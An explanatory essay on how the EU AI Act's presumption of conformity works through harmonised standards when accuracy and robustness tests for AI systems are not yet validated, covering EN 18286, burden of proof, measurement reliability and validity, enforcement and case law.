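# Legal presumption of conformity for AI systems when the tests are not yet validated

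## What a standard, a legal presumption and a valid measurement are

Under the presumption of conformity in European Union product law, authorities must treat a product made to a recognised technical standard as meeting the legal requirements which that standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The EU has used this rule since the 1980s for goods such as toys and machinery. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the rule to AI systems in sensitive uses. There is no generally validated method for measuring some of the properties the Act requires of those systems, including accuracy and robustness.

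### Standards and the people who write them

A technical standard is an agreed way to make, do or test something. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, a guide by the two largest European standards bodies, describes it as a "consensus-built, repeatable way of doing something". For example, toy makers use a series of standards called EN 71. In one of its tests, for toys meant for children under three, the tester places any small part in a cylinder of fixed size. A part that fits wholly inside fails, because a child could choke on it. Anyone with the cylinder can run the test, and two testers will nearly always get the same result.

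Committees of experts, rather than governments, write standards. The experts come from industry, public administration, universities, consumer groups and elsewhere. The best-known international body is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which has more than 250 active technical committees. In Europe, the standards bodies are CEN, CENELEC for electrical goods, and ETSI for telecommunications. The members of CEN and CENELEC are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, which stop their own work on a subject once a committee takes it up. The committee drafts a text by consensus, opens it to public comment and puts it to a weighted vote, with a second vote if the draft needs technical changes. Every member must then adopt the resulting standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. A review follows within five years.

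The European Commission estimates that developing a standard takes six years on average and hopes to cut this to four with a proposal it published in October 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The proposal would also let interim documents support a claim of conformity while the full standard is still being prepared. It would repeal the present law on standardisation, as Adach (2026) explains in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, but Parliament and Council have yet to examine the proposal.

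The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory". This also applies to a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that one of the three bodies wrote at the Commission's request to support an EU law. According to CEN-CENELEC's *European Standardization*, about 30% of CEN and CENELEC standards began with such a request. A reform of 1985 explains why the EU commissions standards but leaves compliance voluntary.

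### The New Approach: the law states results, standards state methods

Under what is now called the Old Approach, European legislators wrote each product's technical details into law and had to amend the law whenever the technology changed. (The EU still regulates cars, food and cosmetics this way.) The *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* set out a system in which the law would contain only essential requirements, which are results that a product must achieve. Standards bodies would write the technical specifications, which would remain voluntary. National authorities would have to presume that a product made to a harmonised standard met the essential requirements.

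In the toy example, the law requires that a small child cannot choke on the toy, and the standard supplies the cylinder. A manufacturer may use a different method, but then has to prove that the toy is safe. Under the 1985 outline, such a manufacturer was expected to obtain an attestation from an independent body. According to CEN's *The 'New Approach'*, standards are kept voluntary so that manufacturers can choose and adapt their technology, and so that the law, which names only results, does not become obsolete as technology advances. The presumption takes effect once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a step known as citation.

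Under this arrangement, the Council required that standards "offer a guarantee of quality" with regard to the essential requirements and that public authorities remain responsible for safety. The resolution also allowed a government to take a dangerous product off the market even if it came with proof of conformity. The causes the government could report to the Commission included "a shortcoming in the standards themselves".

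The Council also wanted legislators to word essential requirements so precisely that a certification body could judge a product against them straight away, even with no standard available. This condition gets less attention but matters more for AI. When requirements are that precise, a standard saves work, but a competent inspector could reach the same conclusion without it. If the inspector has no other way to judge the product, the standard in practice settles what the requirement means.

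### The AI Act in outline

The AI Act follows the 1985 pattern. Its essential requirements apply to high-risk AI systems, which are those used for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, or in certain products that EU law already regulates. The requirements fall mainly on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 require a risk management system, data governance, technical documentation, automatic logs, information for those who deploy the system, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before sale, the system must go through a conformity assessment, a check by the provider or, in some cases, by a notified body, which is an outside organisation that a state has authorised to do such checks. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for the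 supporting standards. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products.

The European Union's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout its life, but it gives no figure. Article 8, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the amended Act, adds that what the requirements demand depends partly on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An inspector would probably struggle to certify a system directly from this wording. The legislators seem to have known this, because Article 15 also calls on the Commission to work with metrology authorities, the public institutes responsible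 for units and methods of measurement, to encourage the development of benchmarks, which would have little point if settled methods already existed.

One defence of the vague wording is that a figure in the Act would have become outdated even sooner than one in a standard. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief by the JRC, the Commission's own research centre, notes that many AI techniques now pass from laboratory to product very quickly, and that standards may be unable to prescribe metrics (rules that turn observations of a system into a number) and thresholds for every high-risk system.

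### How a measurement matures

Standards usually come late in a technique's development. CEN-CENELEC want them to rest on "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write that standardisation presupposes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results, an assumption they think AI unsettles. A system that ranks job applicants can illustrate what a measurement needs before outsiders can rely on it.

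A valid measurement first needs a defined quantity, and "accuracy" alone is not one. A ranking of job applicants might be accurate because it matches the choices of experienced recruiters, or because the people it ranks highest do the job well. A ranking can be accurate in one sense and not the other. Somebody has to decide which of these to measure, and for which applicants and jobs.

The next requirement is a procedure that gives the same result when repeated. This is easy with a ruler, but many AI systems produce different outputs from the same input, and fixing the random elements often yields a test that no longer resembles the system in use. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose requiring the measured property to be stable, rather than the outputs to be identical. The tester takes a baseline with everything fixed, then varies the conditions in a controlled way and records how much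 the score changes.

A mature measurement comes with a stated uncertainty. Suppose the system gets 950 of 1,000 test cases right. If the cases are independent and typical of real use, the standard error of that 95% is the square root of 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000, or about 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. With 100 cases, the interval would be about three times as wide. If the pass mark is 94%, a provider who reports only the 95% has not shown that the system passes. The formula accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases, not for the possibility that those cases are unlike the applicants the system will meet, which is often the larger worry.

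Different laboratories must also get consistent results. The usual check is to send the same object to several laboratories and compare their measurements. For an AI system, this means sending the model along with the test data, software environment and scoring rules, since a difference in any of these can change the score. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to supply a packaged environment in which a third party can rerun the tests, and require laboratories to report how much results vary between runs and between machines.

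The last and hardest requirement is evidence that the number tracks the property people care about. For the toy cylinder, this means checking whether the objects children have choked on would have failed the test, which is necessary however carefully the cylinder is used.

Measurements have not always developed in this order. People used thermometers long before anyone had a good theory of temperature, and using them helped produce that theory. So an immature measurement can still be useful, and some of these steps may be impossible until many people run the same test.

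### Reliability and validity

The first four steps mostly concern reliability, the degree to which repeating a test, or running it in another laboratory, gives the same result. The last step concerns validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. For example, a bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is reliable because repeated weighings give the same figure, but that figure is wrong.

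How much the error matters depends on the use. The scale can still show whether someone lost weight this month, because the 3 kg cancels out, and it ranks people correctly by weight. But if a playground uses it to enforce a 100 kg limit on a trampoline, it will turn away everyone who really weighs between 97 and 100 kg. A scale that read 3 kg too low would be worse, since the playground would let on people of up to 103 kg. Legal requirements tend to set a threshold, like the trampoline's weight limit, so a test that is accurate enough to compare two AI systems may not be accurate enough to decide whether either is lawful.

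The scale is also an easy case, because its owner can put a known weight on it and find the fault. Nobody has a known weight for robustness. Where there is no such reference, researchers have to build up the case for validity from several kinds of evidence. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, a paper on tests of AI agents, takes the main kinds over from psychology, which has long had to measure things that nobody can put on a scale:

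- Content validity: the test covers the whole of the property, and not just the part that is easy to score.
- Criterion validity: the score agrees with an outside measure of the property, such as performance in real use.
- Convergent validity: the score goes up and down with the scores of other tests of related properties.
- Discriminant validity: the score does not go up and down with things that ought to have nothing to do with it, such as the length of an answer.

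Reviews of AI benchmarks have found weaknesses on several of these counts.

Reliability is much easier to demonstrate than validity, but it does not prove a test's quality, and measuring it takes some care. Many AI tests need human or automated graders to judge the answers. If two graders each pass 90% of the answers at random, they will still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Cohen's kappa, the usual statistic for two fixed graders, corrects for this chance agreement. It is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. If two graders with the same pass rates agreed on 91% of cases, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Caban proposes that scoring used to decide legal compliance should reach at least 0.80 on a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.67 for exploratory work. The 0.80 threshold is his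 own suggestion, not a regulator's rule.

Even a perfect score on such a statistic would not show that the test is valid, because graders can agree on a distorted signal, as Caban points out. In some agent tests, for example, a second AI model plays the customer. If that model doesn't talk like real customers, every grader can agree on every transcript and the result will still be weak evidence of how the agent treats real people.

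Imperfect tests are not in themselves a reason for the law to wait. Bisconti and Galisai list the weaknesses of AI evaluation but still want standards, because without them each provider would have to invent its own proof and each assessor would have to judge it from scratch. But the presumption of conformity gives a passed test legal weight that does not depend on how mature the test is. This raises the question of what follows when the law attaches that presumption to a test that has not gone through these steps.

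## How following a standard comes to count as obeying the law

A finished standard gains legal effect only when it is cited, and only for the legal requirements it covers. The first standard cited under the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, which deals with quality management systems, the procedures a provider uses to organise and check its own work. Its citation came nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request.

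### From request to citation

The Commission starts the process by sending CEN and CENELEC a standardisation request, which sets out the legal requirements the standards should cover. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, dates the AI request to May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The Commission replaced that request in 2025, once the Act's text was final.

JTC 21 then writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings and comment on the law, but do not draft or vote. In February 2026, the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven of its staff were observers in the committee, including five from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure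 and scope, and how the standards fitted together. The Commission had also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, for quality management. It decided against this because the standard and the Act have different aims and different concepts of risk, so JTC 21 had to write a new standard.

A harmonised standard has a table at the back, called Annex Z (Annex ZA where there is only one), that links its clauses to provisions of the law. The table shows which legal requirements a provider can be presumed to meet by following each clause. Suppose a standard on robustness covered noisy input but not feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs. Annex Z should then leave out Article 15's separate requirement on feedback loops, and a provider who followed the whole standard would still have to address them in some other way.

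The draft then goes to public enquiry, in which national standards bodies collect comments. Organisations with partner or liaison status can also comment. Smith counts 17 of them in JTC 21, including the European Trade Union Confederation and Equinet, the network of equality bodies. EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to reach this stage, in autumn 2025. Prickett reports in *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* that CEN and CENELEC announced measures to speed up publication on 30 October. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, after their national members voted.

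Next, the Commission assesses the finished text. It can hire outside consultants for this, but for AI it has chosen to rely on its own staff in the AI Office and the JRC. They work from a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC. According to the European Commission, the wording must leave no room for arbitrary choices, tests must be reproducible and appropriate, and requirements must concern the product and not the competence or resources of the company. (The last criterion fits EN 18286 badly, since a quality management standard is about the company. But so is the legal provision behind it.)

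Reproducibility is an aspect of reliability. Of these criteria, only "appropriate" comes close to requiring validity, and an assessor could probably judge a test appropriate because it looks sensible and experts agreed on it. As the Commission describes them, the criteria don't require evidence that systems which pass the test perform better in use.

There is some dispute over who is responsible for the content of the standards. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce and could only decide whether to endorse it. The group complained to the European Ombudsman. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission accepted a duty to monitor the work closely and check the result against the law, but maintained that it may not interfere with technical content. The Ombudsman closed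 the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and described the Commission's review as meaningful and substantive, but suggested ways to make the procedure more transparent.

Her finding is reassuring evidence that a review takes place, but weaker evidence of how the Commission will judge a test of accuracy or robustness, because EN 18286, the first AI standard to complete the process, contains organisational procedures. AI Office staff also attend the drafting and then help to assess the outcome. This lets them catch faults early, but they may find it awkward to reject a text they have been commenting on for years.

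If the assessment is favourable, the Commission cites the standard. It cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). On 23 July, the British standards body BSI had advertised EN 18286 as "providing presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act" in *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026). The standard did not yet provide that presumption, because the Commission did not cite it until almost twelve weeks later.

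### What Article 40(1) grants

Article 40(1) of the AI Act gives the presumption to high-risk systems and general-purpose AI models that are "in conformity with harmonised standards or parts thereof" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*). A provider can use part of a standard and get the presumption for that part, but the system must conform to it. If the provider ran the standard's test incorrectly, or on an earlier version of the system, there is no presumption, and an authority can say so without having to argue about what the Act requires.

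The presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". In the simplest case, the standard omits part of a requirement. For example, a standard for systems that rank job applicants might cover how to measure accuracy when the system is sold, but not whether it stays accurate as the applicants change. Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, so the provider would have to prove compliance with that part by other means.

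It is less clear what happens when a standard addresses a requirement with a poor test. On one reading, the standard "covers" the requirement because Annex Z lists it and the Commission accepted the listing. On another, the standard covers the requirement only as far as passing the test shows that the system meets it, so a poor test never had any legal effect. The second reading would protect the public better, but a provider could never know in advance whether it had a presumption, and someone would have to prove the standard adequate before anyone could presume anything. That would defeat most of the presumption's purpose, so I think the first reading is more natural.

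If so, the limit protects against incomplete standards but does little about invalid tests. Those have to be discovered when an authority disputes a particular system or a government objects to the standard.

### EN 18286 and the wrong section of the Act

EN 18286 sets requirements for the provider's organisation. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard above all to Article 17, which obliges providers of high-risk systems to have written procedures for matters such as testing, data management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The standard's Annex ZA is therefore meant to cover Article 17. It does not cover the requirements for the system itself in Articles 9 to 15, which include accuracy and robustness. A provider could follow EN 18286 and still sell a system that ranks job applicants badly, because a procedure for testing does not settle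 which test to use or what score is good enough.

For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) grants the presumption for the requirements in Section 2 of the Act's chapter on those systems (Articles 8 to 15). The first standard cited under the Act covers Article 17, which is in Section 3, among the obligations of providers. Read literally, Article 40(1) therefore gives no presumption to a provider who follows that standard.

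The European Commission's standardisation request seems to support the literal reading, since it describes the presumption as one of conformity with Articles 9 to 15. But the Commission also requested a standard on Article 17 and then cited that standard, which is usually done to create a presumption. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also added a passage to Article 40(2) about future standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The passage refers to a presumption of conformity with requirements or obligations in "Sections 2 and 3". The legislators apparently assumed that the presumption could extend to Section 3, but they did not amend Article 40(1), which grants the presumption.

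The difference may be small in practice, because an inspector will probably accept EN 18286 as good evidence either way. But in a dispute, the literal reading would require the provider to show that its procedures satisfy Article 17, while the broader reading would require the authority to show that they do not.

### Who has to prove what

The presumption's main effect is to shift the burden of proof. Without a cited standard, the provider of the job-ranking system has to choose a measure of accuracy, defend it and show that the result is "appropriate", and an authority can reject the evidence as unconvincing. With a cited standard, the provider shows that it ran the prescribed test and passed. It is then up to public authorities to disprove conformity, as the European Commission explains in its questions and answers on AI standards.

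Suppose everyone agrees that 94% accuracy is appropriate, and a standard lets a system pass if it scores at least 94% on 1,000 cases. As in the earlier example, the provider's system gets 950 right. It passes, but the provider has not shown that its true accuracy is at least 94%. An authority then tests it on 1,000 new cases and finds 935 correct. The 95% confidence interval for this result runs from about 92.0% to 95.0%, so the authority has not shown that the true accuracy is below 94% either. If proof requires 95% confidence, neither side can prove its case, and the side with the burden of proof loses.

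More test cases would settle that dispute, but not one about validity. If the authority believes that the standard measures the wrong kind of accuracy, it needs a better measure, and the provider can reply that nobody has validated that one either. With a toy, the authority can point to a part that a child choked on. With an AI system that selects job applicants, the authority may have to wait for data on how the selected applicants performed, and those data won't cover the applicants the system rejected.

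Placing the burden of proof on the provider is also unfair when no accepted measurement exists, because even a careful company with a good system may be unable to prove that it complies. The outcome would then depend largely on what a particular inspector finds persuasive. The presumption moves this uncertainty from the provider to the authority, and so to the people the authority protects.

In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission described manufacturers who rely on cited standards as "automatically deemed compliant". That wording is stronger than Article 40(1), which creates a presumption that an authority can rebut. The Act does use "deemed" elsewhere. Under a paragraph that the Digital Omnibus added to Article 42, systems that meet certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act "shall be deemed to comply" with the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

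### Who checks before sale

In most listed uses, no outsider examines the system before sale, whether or not the provider followed a standard. Article 43(2) prescribes self-assessment for seven of the eight listed areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements of Section 2, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after sale match that documentation. Following a cited standard makes this work easier and the result harder to challenge.

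The eighth area is biometrics, which covers remote identification of people, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and emotion recognition. In this area, applying a standard also affects how a system is assessed. Under Article 43(1), a provider that has applied harmonised standards to show compliance with Section 2 may choose between self-assessment and assessment by a notified body. A notified body is compulsory if no such standards exist and no common specifications (technical rules adopted by the Commission) are available, or if the provider has applied only part of the standard.

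A weak standard could therefore do more damage in biometrics than elsewhere, because it would shift the burden of proof and also let the provider avoid the one independent examination the Act would otherwise require. EN 18286 does not let providers avoid that examination, because it does not address the requirements on the system itself, which are in Section 2. Providers can avoid it only when the Commission has cited standards for those requirements.

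For AI in regulated products, the assessment procedure comes from the law on the product. Some of those laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. The AI Act allows this only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the requirements of Section 2, a condition that the European Union's Digital Omnibus restates. If even one standard were missing, for example on robustness, the manufacturer could not assess its own product unless a common specification covered the missing requirements.

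The Omnibus moved machinery out of the group of products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into machinery law. Until there are cited standards or common specifications for those requirements, a machine that follows the AI Act's standards gets a presumption of conformity under machinery law too, so any flaw in those standards would carry over to machinery.

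### When an authority disagrees

Market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products on the market, can challenge a system after it is sold. Under Article 79, an authority that has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. Article 74 gives the authority access to the documentation, the training and test data and, in some circumstances, the source code. If the authority finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. If the operator does not act, the authority can restrict or ban the system in its own country.

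The authority must then tell the Commission and the other member states, and say whether the breach results from shortcomings in a harmonised standard. The 1985 resolution had a similar provision. Such reports let regulators learn from an individual case that a test is bad, although somebody has to notice the case first.

Under Article 82, if the authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, it must require the operator to remove the risk. The authority therefore does not need to prove that the standard's test was invalid. Evidence of harm might be enough, for instance if a system passed every test but regularly misidentified people from one ethnic group. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

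This is probably the most important protection against a weak test, but it works on one system at a time, and usually after people have begun using that system. The authority also has to demonstrate a risk. That may be straightforward when a machine injures someone, but it is harder when a system makes slightly worse decisions about thousands of people, none of whom can tell from their own case that anything went wrong.

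In some cases the authority will be the AI Office. The Digital Omnibus put it in charge of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The office could have to argue that a system fails the Act's requirements even though it passed a test that the office's staff had judged good enough to cite.

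### What the presumption means in court

In 2016, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the status of harmonised standards in *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14). An Irish builder had put crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Dublin. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the floors. The builder sued the supplier, and the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the European standard for such stone, which the contract referred to indirectly.

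The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the European Commission has cited it, even though a private body wrote it and nobody has to follow it. The Court could therefore interpret it. One reason it gave was that the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the standard's development. The Commission told the Ombudsman that after the ruling it tightened its procedures and moved citations to the Official Journal's series for legislation.

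Another part of the judgment matters more to people harmed by a product that met a standard. The law on construction products presumed that stone made to the standard was fit for use. The Court ruled that this presumption did not bind the Irish court when it decided, under ordinary sales law, whether the stone was of merchantable quality and fit for its purpose. Similarly, a presumption meant for regulators may not protect an AI provider from an unhappy customer's claim.

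Following a standard also does not give immunity under product liability law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The injured person must normally prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But courts must presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage. Conformity with a cited standard could make such a breach harder to show, and a court may also treat conformity as evidence that the product was safe. The directive excuses a producer if the defect results from compliance with legal requirements, but a producer who follows a voluntary standard would struggle to use this defence because the law allowed other approaches.

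The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it gives little help to someone whom a faulty system wrongly rejected for a job. That person would have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

### Who can read the standard

Standards bodies sell harmonised standards and claim copyright in them. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four, three on toys from the EN 71 series and one on nickel. The Commission refused, and the EU's General Court agreed with it. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment in case C-588/21 P. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because harmonised standards form part of EU law and citizens need to be able to find out what the law is.

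The European Commission (2024) now acknowledges, in a decision citing other standards, that people may request those standards under the EU's rules on access to documents. This is less than free publication, and EN 18286 is still on sale, for example in iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Commission also argues that the ruling applies only after a standard is cited, because a draft has no legal effect. The public would then have no right under the ruling to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. This is a reasonable reading of the judgment, but it gives outside researchers a right to see a test method only once the method has legal force. To influence it earlier, they have to use the public enquiry or join a committee.

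### Why the missing standards delayed the law

The requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. In the recitals, the European Union attributes the postponement to delays in producing standards, common specifications and guidance and in setting up national authorities. It concludes that these delays threatened to make the requirements ineffective and much more expensive to comply with.

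Harmonised standards are voluntary, and the 1985 resolution called for essential requirements precise enough for a certification body to apply without them, so in principle the lack of standards should not have mattered so much. Yet few people seemed to want the AI Act to start without them. The postponement suggests that the Act's requirements are not precise enough, or at least that legislators did not trust companies and inspectors to manage with the legal text alone.

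The delay also has a lasting effect on which systems the law covers. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules generally do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus explains that if a provider lawfully sold one unit in time, it may go on selling others of the same type and model. (Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

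The adopted law sets fixed new dates for the requirements to start, whether or not standards are ready. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to link the start to the availability of standards and other support, with final deadlines in case these came late. If the standards on accuracy and robustness are not ready by December 2027, providers will have to prove compliance without a presumption of conformity, and those in biometrics will need a notified body unless the Commission has adopted common specifications. This puts pressure on JTC 21 to finish the standards and on the Commission to cite them, whether or not the measurements have matured by then.

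## What the AI Act's standards ask providers to measure

*Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (C(2025) 3871, 2025) is the European Commission's current request to CEN and CENELEC. It calls for standards in ten areas: risk management, the governance and quality of datasets, record keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Bias and explainability are not separate areas. Bias is covered mainly under datasets, and explainability mainly under transparency and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, which was ten weeks after the Commission adopted the request.

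### Asking for tests that may not exist

The Commission wants the standards to contain, "where applicable", testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for checking compliance. It also wants them to take account of the state of the art, which it defines as a developed stage of technical capability, based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice in the field. The state of the art does not necessarily include research that is still experimental or has "insufficient technological maturity".

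For a toy or a lift, a standard can easily follow the instructions to keep to consolidated findings and to include objective tests, because the consolidated findings include good tests. The two instructions are harder to reconcile for robustness. If no method of measuring it has matured, any objective test has to come from unsettled research. JTC 21 can't leave robustness out, because the Commission asks for full coverage of Articles 9 to 15.

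The wording does leave a way out. Objective criteria are necessary only "where applicable", and the specifications may be "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based". JTC 21 can therefore write a process standard, which says what an organisation must do and document, not what score a system must reach. (A recital of the same request nevertheless describes harmonised standards as "performance-based".)

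The instructions on accuracy already point towards a process standard. The standards must require providers to select accuracy metrics and levels themselves, and to declare, measure and validate them. JTC 21 is to supply metrics only "where justified", for particular kinds of system. On robustness, the Commission asks only that the standards cover everything in Article 15(4), which includes resilience to errors and protection against feedback loops.

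The Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its intended task. Statistical accuracy, the share of answers that are correct, is only one way to measure this. In *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, Shrishak (2023) welcomed essentially the same definition in the earlier request, because a system for diagnosing cancer can have high statistical accuracy and still miss many cancers. But the broader definition makes accuracy harder to measure, because someone first has to decide what counts as doing the task well.

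The legislators' second plan for the missing measurements was to have the Commission encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, under Article 15(2). The Act does not require these to be developed before the standards, though that order would seem natural. It sets no deadline for the benchmarks and gives them no legal effect of their own, so a benchmark could support a presumption of conformity only if a cited standard or a common specification included it. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

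### What the drafts contain

The main draft on measurement is prEN 18229-2, which covers accuracy and robustness ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, it is intended to explain how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. On that description, it does not set minimum scores that a system must reach.

It is also late. In December 2025, ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which reports on JTC 21's work, gave 11 February 2026 as the expected start of the public enquiry. But DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the project, gives January 2027 as the date of the draft's German edition. This suggests the enquiry has slipped by most of a year.

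It is unclear whether accuracy and robustness will stay in one standard. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, an undated listing, describes a separate Part 4 on accuracy alone, while DIN still lists both subjects in Part 2. DIN's entry is probably more reliable because it refers to a specific, dated draft. If the subjects are split, manufacturers of regulated products who want to assess their own products would generally have to wait for both standards.

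The draft standard on computer vision, prEN 18281, goes into more detail. It defines about forty metrics and explains which of them suit which task, such as recognising objects or tracking them through a video. It does not name a best metric, because the right one depends on the purpose of the task and on what counts as success. It gives typical ranges of values to help readers interpret a score, but these ranges are not thresholds. The draft went to public enquiry on 19 March 2026, and iTeh Standards lists 3 March 2027 as its publication date.

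The draft's binding requirements mostly concern reliability. Testers must use the given formulas, guard against errors such as division by zero, make every computation reproducible and, for some metrics, report the settings they used. Those settings can greatly affect the score. Suppose a system draws boxes around the pedestrians in a set of street scenes that contains 100 pedestrians. One metric, detection accuracy, divides the number of correct boxes by the total of correct boxes, missed pedestrians and wrong boxes. A box counts as correct if it overlaps sufficiently with the pedestrian's true position, and the draft gives 0.5 as the typical minimum overlap. If the system draws 95 boxes and 90 meet that minimum, it scores 90 / (90 + 10 + 5), or 86%. If the tester instead sets the minimum at 0.75 and only 70 boxes meet it, the score falls to 70 / (70 + 30 + 25), or 56%.

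The draft also states that its metrics describe performance at one moment under defined test conditions, and that they cannot by themselves guarantee stable performance at other times or under other conditions. For that, it refers to the robustness assessment in prEN 18229-2, which seems to leave much of the choice to the provider. Two related international drafts take a similar approach. ISO 23282 explains how to select and apply metrics for language systems, and ISO/IEC 24029-3 does the same for statistical methods of assessing the robustness of neural networks. According to ETUC, both were still out for comment or ballot in December 2025.

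JTC 21 had made less progress on datasets and bias. In December 2025 it expected working drafts, which come before public enquiry, "by late 2025, early 2026". The dataset standard is to define metrics for qualities such as representativeness, completeness and correctness. The JRC wants such a standard to include criteria for choosing among these metrics and to specify what evidence providers need to support their choice, but does not mention pass marks.

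The bias standard is to define measures of bias and requirements for assessing and treating it. ETUC again mentions no threshold in its summary. The standard's scope includes bias that is "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so the provider may help decide which biases count as a problem, as well as how to measure them. This is partly sensible, since a system for recruiting nurses should favour people with nursing qualifications, but the applicants have no say in the specification.

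### Why the provider gets to choose

The JRC thinks harmonised standards should consist mainly of horizontal requirements, which apply to many types of AI system across sectors. Each provider then works out how to apply them to its own system, given the intended use and the risks. The main reason is the variety of systems the Act covers. A recruitment tool and a tumour detector both have to be accurate, but no single minimum accuracy would suit both. Even two recruitment tools might need different minimums if one suggests applicants to a manager and the other rejects them outright.

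The JRC wants requirements precise enough to verify, and it points out that a document containing only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. It also says the requirements should ensure that the provider's metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". It is hard to see how a provider could demonstrate this without some evidence of validity.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues are less hopeful. They identify four choices behind any claim that a system is accurate: which metrics to use, how to balance them, what data to measure them on, and what level to accept. All four involve value judgements, such as whether it is worse to miss a tumour or to alarm a healthy patient. They predict that the standards will mostly support "procedural compliance" and leave these choices to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the Act. They argue that European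 standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value and that there is no scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across fields. They expect much the same of standards for specific tasks, and prEN 18281 has so far matched that prediction.

The choice of metric and threshold can determine whether a system passes. Suppose a system sorts 1,000 job applicants, of whom 100 are suitable, and accepts 60 of the suitable ones and 40 of the others. It is right about 920 applicants, or 92%, but finds only 60% of the suitable people. It would pass if the provider required 90% of all decisions to be correct, but fail if the provider required it to find 80% of suitable applicants. Either choice might follow the same process standard, and the provider would have to explain it, but every provider has a commercial interest in choosing the metric on which its product scores best.

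Under such a standard, the presumption depends on how the provider chose the level rather than on the level the system reached. An authority that considers 60% far too low cannot cite a minimum score, because the standard sets none. It can argue that the provider's justification did not meet the standard, so the presumption does not apply. Otherwise it has to prove that the level is not "appropriate" under Article 15, even though the provider chose and documented it properly.

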